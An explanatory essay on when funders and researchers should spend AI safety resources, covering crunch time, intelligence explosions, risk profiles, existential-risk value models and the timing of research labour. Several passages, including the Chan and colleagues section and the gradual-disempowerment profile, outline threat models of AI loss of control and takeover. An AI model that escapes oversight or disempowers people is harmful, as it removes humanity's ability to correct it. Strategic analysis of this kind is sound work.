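# When to spend AI safety effort: acting now or holding resources for crunch time

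## What the timing question is

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or loss of control. The foundations, companies and governments that fund this work, and the researchers and campaigners who do it, have to decide when to act as well as what to do. Some want to spend now, while others want to keep a reserve of money, staff time or influence for a short, dangerous period they expect around the arrival of human-level AI.

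Suppose a foundation with $100 million for AI safety is deciding how much to grant this year. If it grants $20 million and invests the other $80 million at 5 percent a year, it will have about $102 million in five years and about $130 million in ten. But if the danger arrives in year three, most of the money will be unspent and the research it could have paid for won't exist. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same trade-off. Spending more now makes it more likely that enough research exists if AGI comes soon, while spending later lets investment returns pay for more research in total. In the essay's model, humanity goes extinct if there is too little research when AGI arrives, and leftover money is useful only if AGI turns out friendly.

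Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. The boundary is blurry. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly enough to plan a route around it, but as the mist thickens around them, they can't tell exactly when they entered it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems are AGI.

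The foundation's first grants this year go to the best groups it can find, and later grants go to weaker groups or to good groups that already have most of the money they can use. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent in the same period achieves less than the one before. If progress grew with the square root of a year's spending in millions of dollars, $100 million spent in one year would buy 10 units of progress, while $25 million in each of four years would buy 5 units a year, or 20 in all. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to spread spending out, provided all four years come before the danger does.

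A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of later success. One reason to discount is that the decisive moment may come before a reserve is spent. If that moment has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a reserve has only about a 35 percent chance of still being useful after ten years. Even with 5 percent interest, its expected usefulness shrinks by about 5.5 percent a year, unless a later dollar buys more than an earlier one. With a low discount rate, it can be better to invest now and give more later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses the term "patient philanthropist" for a donor with a low discount rate who does this.

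Lead time is the calendar time between starting a piece of work and getting its benefit. Ord estimates about five years for a book, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's schedule and the year or more before the book has much effect. He gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of transforming the world within those five years, so on his numbers a book project keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

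### Why some people expect a crunch

Crunch time is a period of months to a few years in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research and much of the risk is concentrated. The 2021 essay *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* used "final crunch time" for the last stretch of a few months to a few years, and "crunch time" for the whole of this century. Later writers mostly dropped the "final". Estimates of its length vary. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a window of perhaps 12 months in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

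The main reason to expect such a period is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, very fast AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over a growing share of research work, making the research workforce larger and faster. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The fast version of the loop runs on software, because software improvements can go back into the research almost at once, whereas new chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

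Diminishing returns slow progress, because easy discoveries run out and later ones take more labour. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, for the returns to research effort. With full automation, progress slows over time if *r* is below 1, holds its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* in three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

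An intelligence explosion is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, experiments need computing power that may not grow fast enough, and a single large training run can take three months or more. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), specialists in this area disagreed about whether an explosion is possible and when it might happen.

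Chan and colleagues worry that speed could lead to harm in three ways. First, defences would lag. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. Second, they expect that humans who drop out of the research process would lose both the chance and the expertise to notice faults in the systems it produces. Third, a state or company with a modest lead could make it decisive before anybody could stop it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue more broadly that if a century of technological progress took only a few years, people would face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession and could not always leave them to future AI.

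Chan and colleagues list several considerations on the other side. AI might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would leave more time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains would still take time. AI could also speed up safety research.

### Four risk profiles

A risk profile is a view of how the chance of catastrophe is distributed over time, and a single crunch is one possible profile. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a January 2023 essay, considers how all the decisions that affect how advanced AI turns out might be spread over the years. They might cluster once or several times. Their importance might decline gradually as people lose power, or the most important ones might already have been made. Four profiles cover most of the disagreement about when to spend.

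In the early-window profile, most of the risk falls in one crunch time within the next few years, such as around 2028. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects such a world to look much like the present one, probably with the same US president and the same leading companies. Help has to be ready almost at once, so work with a five-year lead time mostly misses the window. Money that a funder still holds afterwards has not helped reduce the risk.

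The later-window profile also has one crunch time, but around 2035 or 2045. Ord suggests that by then other companies may lead, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulators. This leaves time to train researchers, found organisations and let investments grow. Plans that depend on who runs which company or ministry today will probably be out of date.

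On the recurring profile, the problem returns in a new form with each generation of AI systems, and methods that controlled one generation need reworking for the next. Help is therefore useful in every generation, which favours steady capacity over one large release of funds, since a foundation that spends its whole reserve on the first generation has nothing left for the second. Early work may also remain useful, because its lessons can carry over.

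The fourth profile is slow erosion of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe an economy in which human labour's share of income falls toward zero and AI systems make more and more of the decisions, while growth figures look excellent. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), describes many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures. On either account, help is worth most while people still have the influence to use it. A funder who waits for a warning may never get one, or may get it only after the collapse has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these accounts for assuming, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

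Nothing stops two profiles from being true together. Influence could erode for a decade and leave institutions weaker just as a crunch time begins.

### Money, working time and political capital

Money is the easiest resource to hold back, since a foundation can invest it and earn a return while it waits. The harder part is spending it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note, compares arrival dates of 2027, 2035 and 2045 for fully automated AI research. It argues that with a 2027 arrival, the field would run short of skilled people before it ran short of money. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well with so little time to start projects and train staff. A longer timeline would make this easier, and might also include a period when money can buy research labour directly from AI systems.

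Researchers can't save their working time for later, but they can use it to produce something that lasts, such as a result that others build on, a skill, or a student who becomes a colleague. So they have to choose between working on the risk directly and making later efforts stronger. In the 2023 essay on crunch time, the phrase is partly a signal to switch from strengthening later efforts to direct work. The growth from investing in later efforts can be substantial. The research note estimates that the effective altruism community, a network of donors and researchers many of whom work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. It also acknowledges that movements fade or drift from their aims.

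Political capital is the credibility, relationships and public support that let a group influence decisions. It is less predictable than money or working time. A failed campaign can make decision-makers less willing to listen next time, while a successful one can bring new allies. Political capital can also shrink if unused, because officials change jobs and contacts lapse. Many people who work on AI safety are now employees or collaborators of the leading AI companies, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* predicts that this influence will weaken if AGI comes late, as governments take over projects or the lead passes to China. Ord warns that a group that persuades ministers to expect AGI by a named year may lose their trust if it hasn't arrived by then, and would enter a later crunch time with less influence than it has today.

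The three resources can be converted into one another, but slowly and with some loss. Money can pay for a training programme, but not for the experience its graduates will have after five years. A large grant to a new policy institute does not make legislators trust the institute. A foundation that saves only cash is therefore betting that others will have trained the people and earned the trust by the time it wants to spend.

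### When the risk comes and when effort works

Much of the argument about timing confuses the question of which years carry the risk with the question of when effort against it achieves most. *What’s going on with ‘crunch time’?* separates them by considering both how important each decision is and how easy it is to influence, which depends on who is trying to influence it. For example, a choice inside a company's secret project in 2030 might decide the whole outcome, but a foundation might have no way to affect it. A law passed in 2027 that lets outside inspectors into such projects might matter less in itself but be something the foundation can influence.

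People often claim that work is worth more near the end. *Slowing AI crunch time* examines this claim by asking what would be different then that would make actions more or less effective. One possible difference is knowledge. According to *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, researchers in the last stretch will understand better how AGI works and may have early versions to test, but they will be under severe time pressure because a rival may deploy first. The best time to act can also come well before the end. Under slow erosion, the risk might build over decades, while the best chance to affect it lasts only for the months in which a parliament drafts its first AI law.

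The likelihood of each scenario also matters. Suppose a donor thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in an early window and an 80% chance of arriving in a later one, and expects a grant to remove three units of risk in the early case and one in the later case. Weighted by probability, the early case contributes 0.6 units and the later case 0.8, so the later case counts for more even though the grant does less there. If the grant would remove five units in the early case, that case would count for more, even with the donor's view of when AGI will come unchanged.

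*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* adds that success may not be equally valuable in every scenario. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automated AI research arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. At the top of that range, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should target the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.5 points. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly meet that threshold, but it is less clear that funders do. The note presents these figures as rough and describes some of their inputs as "illegible guesses".

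## How the spread of risk over time sets the schedule

A simple model shows how to turn a risk profile into a budget. It divides the coming years into three periods, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the chances of catastrophe in each, in percentage points. A funder has a fixed sum today and sets aside part of it for each period. Spending *x* in a period with risk *r* reduces harm in proportion to *r*·ln(*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

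The logarithm means that each doubling of spending achieves the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this is roughly what to expect when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution might cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, with equal probability. Each tenfold increase in spending within that range then adds the same amount to the chance of success.

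### Earmarking money in proportion to risk

An extra dollar spent in a period reduces harm in proportion to *r*/*x*, the period's risk divided by the money allocated to it. If this ratio is higher in one period than in another, the funder can reduce total harm by moving money there until the ratios are equal. They are equal only when each period's share of the money matches its share of the total risk.

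Suppose a funder has $100 million and the total risk is 10 points, spread over three periods. If the risk is concentrated, with 1, 8 and 1 points in successive periods, the funder should set aside $10 million, $80 million and $10 million. If it is more even, at 3, 3 and 4 points, the funder should set aside $30 million, $30 million and $40 million. In both cases the funder holds back most of the money at first, so even believing that risk is spread out is a reason to spend steadily rather than quickly.

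Interest doesn't change these shares. Suppose the periods are five years apart and investments earn 5 percent a year. The money for the middle period will have grown by more than a quarter by the time the funder spends it. This growth gives the funder more to spend per dollar saved, but it also makes each extra dollar less useful, and with a logarithm the two effects cancel exactly. If an earmark *e* grows by a factor *g*, then ln(*e*·*g*) = ln(*e*) + ln(*g*), and the funder's choice of *e* doesn't affect ln(*g*). A fall in the price of research leaves the shares unchanged for the same reason.

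The examples so far assume that each dollar helps only in the period when the funder spends it, but research results, trained people and laws last longer. Suppose instead that half the effect of any spending carries over to the next period and a quarter to the one after, still ignoring interest for now. On the spread profile, the best earmarks then change from (30, 30, 40) to (60, 30, 10), in millions of dollars. The $60 million spent in the first period still counts as $30 million in the second and $15 million in the third, so the later periods need less new money.

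For the concentrated risk profile, the earmarks change from (10, 80, 10) to (20, 80, 0). The last period gets nothing because earlier spending is still worth $45 million in that period, which is more than its single point of risk would justify.

Once work carries over, interest starts to matter, because the funder has to weigh spending early, which helps in several periods, against saving, which lets the money grow. With the same 5 percent return and five-year periods, the earmarks for the spread profile are about (49, 30, 21), so interest undoes part of the shift towards early spending.

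The result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the harm removed grew with the square root of spending instead, the funder would concentrate spending much more on the largest risks. At 5 percent interest and with no carry-over, about 97 percent of the money would go to the middle period of the concentrated profile, and 56 percent to the last period of the spread one. If returns diminished faster than a logarithm, with the remaining harm shrinking in proportion to 1/*x*, the middle period of the concentrated profile would get only about 58 percent, and higher interest would become a reason to spend sooner. Cotton-Barratt gives the same warning about his own logarithmic models.

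The rule also assumes the risk is equally easy to reduce in every period. If the same effort would remove twice the fraction of the risk in one period, perhaps because companies were more willing to cooperate, the funder should double that period's *r* before calculating the shares. Models that set a spending rate for every year can relax several of these assumptions at once, but they need many more inputs.

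### Who else will work on the late scenarios

Few funders act alone. Suppose that, on the spread profile, other donors have committed nothing to the first period, $20 million to the second and $80 million to the third, in today's money and with no carry-over. The funder's $100 million brings the total to $200 million, which is best split into $60 million, $60 million and $80 million. The funder can reach this split by putting $60 million into the first period, $40 million into the second and nothing into the third.

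Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this reasoning to AI safety research. He compared scenarios in which human-level AI comes within 20 years with those in which it takes 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later scenarios much more likely. But if AI came late, a larger and richer field would have decades to work on the problem, whereas only people already available could help if it came soon. Because returns diminish, an extra year of work is worth more in the early scenarios, where less work will be done in total.

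His direct-value model multiplies three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of late work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of today's soon work ÷ relevance of today's late work) × (total work if AI comes late ÷ total work if it comes soon)

The relevance ratio accounts for nearsightedness, his term for the fact that researchers can see more clearly what will be useful soon than what will be useful in 50 years. He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute, eight for the probability ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon scenarios was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late ones, even though the late ones were between four and five times as likely.

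We can check this against the proportional rule. A probability ratio of 0.22 means the soon scenarios have about 18 percent of the probability, and a work ratio of 10 means they get about 9 percent of the work. That is half the share the rule would give them, so extra work on them is worth about 2.2 times as much as extra work on the later ones, and the relevance ratio raises that to 3.3.

The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model with the opposite assumption, in which today's work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1 percent to all the work ever done on a problem then leaves the total 1 percent higher at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the solution turns out to be necessary.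 The value of new work therefore depends on how much work each problem has already had, since a smaller total is easier to raise by 1 percent. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on this model work on the late scenarios is about one and a half times as valuable.

He expected the truth to lie between the two, because the growth model favours the late scenarios by assuming that growth won't level off before the work is needed. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, that work on the late scenarios should mainly aim to draw in more people, and that there was a weak case for giving more attention to the soon scenarios. He also suspected that researchers were avoiding the soon scenarios for a bad reason, which is that preparing for early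 AI will probably look like a waste of 20 years in hindsight, even if they were right to give it a 1 percent chance.

The numbers are much less reliable than the structure of the models. Estimates of the probability ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.7, and estimates of the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30. In the direct-value model, the lowest answers to every question give 0.12 and the highest give 153. The estimates are also eleven years old, and his "soon" window closes in about 2035. Someone who now thinks the two windows are equally likely, but keeps his other medians, would get 15 from the direct-value model and 3 from the growth model. Both results would favour the early scenarios, but the other medians have probably changed too.

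### If the danger never ends

The models above treat a point of risk as the same loss in every period. Whether that is right depends on what the survivors face afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined this question for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and a century in which it goes extinct has none. The risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century.

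1. The expected value of the future, including this century, is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 percent per century, that is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.
2. Someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risk alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f*·*r*.
3. Surviving this century brings the century itself, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together they come to *v*/*r*.
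4. The gain is *f*·*r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f*·*v*.

If the same risk returns every century, removing all of this century's risk adds the value of exactly one century, however large the risk is. A higher risk means the effort adds more to the chance of survival, but it also shortens the expected future by the same proportion. At 20 percent, the effort adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2 percent, it adds two points, and survival is worth fifty centuries.

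The case for urgency looks even weaker if effort removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk instead of a fixed fraction. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5 centuries when it is 2 percent. Thorstad also lets later centuries become more valuable, which strengthens the case, but much less for people who think the risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries at today's value when the risk is 20 percent, and 49,950 when it is 0.2 percent.

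A reserve that a funder spends entirely on one emergency is a one-off effort in this sense. If an equally dangerous emergency follows in every later century, the money mostly gains the time until the next one. Lasting reductions in risk are worth more. Removing all risk for *N* centuries is worth *N* centuries. If the starting risk is 20 percent per century, removing 90 percent of it in every future century is worth 45 centuries, fifty times as much as doing so in this century alone.

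Constant risk is therefore an argument for methods and institutions that keep working after their founders are gone. That is a demanding standard, and Thorstad doubts that anything people set up today could reduce risk millions of years from now. Even a permanent 10 percent cut, which would be a remarkable achievement, is worth only five-ninths of a century at the same starting risk.

### A danger that passes

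The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation's technology has become powerful enough to destroy it. Civilisations that survive this period are much safer afterwards. Suppose only this century is perilous, with a risk of 20 percent, and every later century has a risk of 0.1 percent. If we survive this century, we can expect about a thousand more, so removing all of this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries, compared with one in the constant-risk model. Removing the present risk is also worth more the higher that risk is, which is not true in the constant-risk model.

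How much this helps depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for removing a tenth of this century's risk when each perilous century carries a 20 percent risk.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
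| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 160 for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, but its formula and table give 16.) The values fall quickly from left to right because people who survive this century still have to survive the other dangerous ones. The paper compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

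Anyone who saves for crunch time is betting that the time of perils will be very short, lasting years instead of centuries. The three-period model also assumes this, because its total risk is limited to 10 percentage points. In the spread profile, people who survive the first period face only about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe in the other two, so it is nearly right to treat a point of risk as an equal loss in every period. This would be badly wrong if 20 percent risks kept returning indefinitely.

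Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds none of them convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that even uniting the world's largest nations would multiply their reasons to reduce existential risk by no more than about twenty, far less than a lasting fall in risk would require. The second comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the people who worry most about existential risk blame new technology, and that the model assumes societies divide their resources optimally. The third is space settlement, which protects against asteroids and volcanoes but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Ord puts the natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential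 risks this century.

The paper sets aside the reason most relevant to AI safety, which is that well-behaved advanced AI might end the danger. *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Bernard for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks this argument into 18 premises. They include claims that misaligned AI is a serious threat now, that aligned AI could bring other existential risks under control and keep them there, and that the long future it protects would be good. The report assigns no probabilities to the premises, but it considers a low credence in the whole argument reasonable. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the whole argument would have less than a 2 percent chance of being true. That figure is probably too low, because some premises make others more likely and, as the report acknowledges, some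 may not be needed.

Thorstad (2022) concluded in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his paper, that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell (2025) objects in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes can dominate an expected value. In the example with one perilous century, a 1 percent credence that the risk will then fall to 0.1 percent per century raises the value of removing this century's risk from one century to about three. If the risk would instead fall to one in a million per century, the same credence raises that value to about 2,000 centuries. So Chappell's argument works, but its strength depends on how safe the world might become.

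A sceptic can reply that 1 percent is itself a substantial claim, since anyone can think up unlikely scenarios with enormous stakes, and giving each 1 percent would be absurd. One commenter on Chappell's post raised, then withdrew, a related worry that a very long future requires absurdly confident forecasts of safety in each distant century. The expected value of the future is still enormous if the risk in the *N*th century falls only as fast as 1/*N*, and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 for the thousandth century is hardly overconfident.

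Another reply to Thorstad, the essay *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions whether a constant rate of risk makes sense. It starts with the 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction that the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used for discounting. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who thinks Stern's rate and a rate one-tenth as large are equally likely should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18 percent. Uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of long survival because almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the rate is low.

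The same essay, drawing on other work by Cotton-Barratt, distinguishes a state risk, which people face for as long as a situation lasts, from a transition risk, which they face once while passing from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk. Superintelligent AI may be largely a transition risk, because much of the danger may be over if humanity survives its arrival. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, a figure its author calls a subjective judgement. It also acknowledges that some risk might persist after superintelligent AI arrives unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over its competitors.

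A one-off effort to reduce AI risk achieves far more if the danger ends after a transition than if it continues. Even a modest chance that AI is this kind of transition risk therefore deserves a lot of weight when a funder chooses a schedule. It supports holding money for the transition if the funder can tell roughly when it will come.

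## When research labour and delay are worth most

Since researchers can't save their working time for later, they have to choose which work to do first. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) lists five factors that affect this choice. One favours doing work late and four favour doing it early, but the factors apply to different kinds of work.

### Ord's five factors

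The factor that favours waiting is nearsightedness, which Cotton-Barratt later included in his relevance ratio. Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem clearly, even though her choice wasn't foolish.

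Course setting means changing the direction of a larger effort. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should train people who can work on several. The movement wastes more effort each year it stays on the wrong course, so finding the mistake in the first year helps more than finding it in the tenth.

Self-improvement is also worth more early, because people then have longer to use what they gain. Ord mentions degrees, better time management and political influence. For organisations he adds greater efficiency and a lower risk of collapse. He counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

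Growth means using labour to get more labour later. An hour's pay invested in the stock market might buy two hours of work after two or three decades. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of work. But growth levels off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Serial depth is the number of steps people have to take one after another. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is standing, and deep research may be similar. This is a reason to start early, but Ord is less certain of this factor than of the others, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

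He concludes that movement building, training and the search for the right course should come first, and most research on specific risks later. He finds it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while labour spent on growth or a better course could achieve ten times as much. He still supports some early research because it can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and give supporters something concrete.

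Some readers wanted more than that when the Global Priorities Project posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than talking about research, which attracts people who like to talk. The same reader added that a movement may disband before its late phase begins. Another thought early researchers have more influence because few others are working yet. A third replied that this advantage cancels out because early researchers take the easiest results and leave harder ones for everyone else.

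Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Expecting to have 25 to 35 years, he recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work. That decade ended in 2024, and some forecasts are now much nearer. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

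A nearer date weakens the case for growth the most. At 10 to 25 percent a year, the range given earlier for the effective altruism community, a movement would be 11 to 265 times as large after 25 years if growth didn't level off first, but only 1.3 to 2 times as large after three years. Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

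### How well early safety research has aged

The history of AI since 2014 is a partial test of Ord's claim about nearsightedness. In a 2023 essay, discussed on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that people had once imagined AGI as the product of agents that compete and evolve in ways humans can't really observe. He added that almost nobody had predicted how far language models would get by learning from human text and preferences. Research that depended on the older picture probably lost much of its relevance.

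Some early safety research did prove useful for later models. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers had developed it by 2017 on much simpler systems, and OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

Even this success may be smaller than it looks. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has written that it became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would have used it. If so, the work partly fits one of Ord's four ways to waste early effort, because the mainstream would have done it anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) disputes this, arguing that few researchers worked at the frontier in those years and that even steps that seem obvious now might otherwise have come later.

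More recent ideas seem to have done well. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra, the host lists subjects she had raised on the show two and a half years earlier, including tests of whether models can act autonomously, probes that detect dangerous conversations from a model's internal activity, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write down. All three have since become influential or standard. She didn't invent all of them, and the host, who is friendly to her, lists only ideas that succeeded. Still, she was looking at language models much like today's, while people in 2014 had to guess what kind of system to prepare for.

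Altman goes further, claiming that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. One reader asked which work he meant. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim because its business is building such models, so the claim is weak evidence by itself.

### Training first or starting at once

Suppose a graduate can produce one unit of research a year now, or three units a year after three years of training. If AGI arrives in ten years, training first yields 21 units, compared with 10 from starting at once. If it arrives in three years, training first yields nothing, compared with 3 units from starting at once. If those are the only two possibilities and every unit counts equally, the graduate should train first unless the early date is more than 79 percent likely.

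But a unit of work may be worth more if AI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt's median estimates of relevance and total work implied that it was worth fifteen times as much. If so, the graduate should start at once if the probability of the early date is above about 20 percent. If it were worth only two or three times as much, the threshold would be between about 55 and 65 percent.

*The Game Board has been Flipped* leans strongly towards urgency. It argues that even a 30 percent chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make that scenario a top priority, and that people should heavily discount plans that need several years of work.

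Training can be worthwhile even when little time is left. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two ways AI might affect human researchers. In the additive model, AI systems produce research alongside people, whose work becomes a small part of the total. In the multiplicative model, AI multiplies what a skilled person can do, perhaps tenfold, because someone has to direct the research and judge its quality.

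Suppose AGI arrives after four years in the graduate's case, and the last year is a crunch in which human skill counts ten times as much. Training first then yields 30 units, and starting at once yields 13. Without the multiplier, training first would yield 3 units and starting at once would yield 4. In practice people also learn by doing research, so the choice is less stark. The essay suggests working on a problem now to be able to supervise AI systems that work on it later, as an academic supervises a graduate student.

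The value of a project also depends on when AGI arrives. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AGI comes soon, while a strong AI safety community in China is more useful if AGI comes late, partly because building one will probably take a long time. People who prepare for early AGI also form a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI doesn't arrive by then. However, some work that would help if AGI comes late loses value if nobody starts it now.

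### Giving up a year now for half a year later

Delaying AGI gives every safety researcher more time to work, and the value of that time depends on when it comes. One reader of Altman's essay quoted a comment on this point and called it "Paul's argument". The comment is probably by Christiano, since the reader linked to the discussion below Conjecture's essay, which mainly criticises his views.

By the comment's estimate, most of the safety community's work is no more than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though the average gap is smaller. As the danger becomes immediate, research becomes much more useful and society invests more in safety. A long period just before catastrophe would therefore be very valuable.

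In the comment's break-even calculation, if faster progress removes a year now but adds half a year later, the trade is even when a late year is worth twice as much as an early one. More generally, if a late year is worth *k* early years, the trade is worthwhile when it adds more than 1/*k* of a year later. If *k* is 10, about five weeks would be enough.

Faster AI progress now could leave more time later by using up an overhang. An overhang exists when the available computing power and known techniques would already allow much more capable AI than anyone has built. Progress jumps when developers exploit it. After that, each further advance has to wait for new chips or new ideas.

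On this reasoning, the comment suggests that the world would probably have been better off if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010 instead of 2020. AI might then have reached its 2023 level in about 2018 and improved more slowly afterwards. But the comment also suggests that faster progress probably became harmful around the time of GPT-3. So someone who accepts the whole argument should wish that earlier progress had been faster but still oppose speeding it up today.

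Conjecture rejects the argument for acceleration altogether. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities sooner. It also argues that small advances compound into large ones. A commenter replied that the compounding claim is wrong for the exponential growth the essay describes. If capability grows as *e*^(*kt*), where *k* is now the growth rate, and a discovery multiplies it by 1 + *a*, AI reaches every later level ln(1 + *a*)/*k* sooner. If capability doubles each year, a 10 percent gain brings the dangerous level forward by about 50 days, whether the discovery comes early or late.

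The essay is more persuasive about incentives. Companies earn money and prestige from faster progress, so they will tend to find arguments for it. Altman wrote that AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff, might be the safest combination, partly because there would be less of an overhang. A reader later pointed out that he was raising money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the supply of computing power. The trade is also lopsided because the early year is certain to be lost, while the later half-year depends on how rivals and chip makers behave.

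### Steps that have to follow one another

Even a highly productive final year before AGI can be too short for research with many serial steps. Suppose a project needs 40 person-years of work that researchers can divide among themselves, and four years of steps that each depend on the last. With *n* researchers it takes 4 + 40/*n* years. Ten researchers need eight years, 40 need five, and 400 need 4.1. Ten researchers hired eight years before AGI would therefore finish in time, but 400 hired one year before would not.

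*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes the same point about progress in general, that extra people can barely speed up sequential work. The essay uses this as a reason to doubt that AGI is very near. If the missing ideas for AGI also have to come one at a time, the danger will take longer to arrive, and safety researchers will have more time to complete their own steps.

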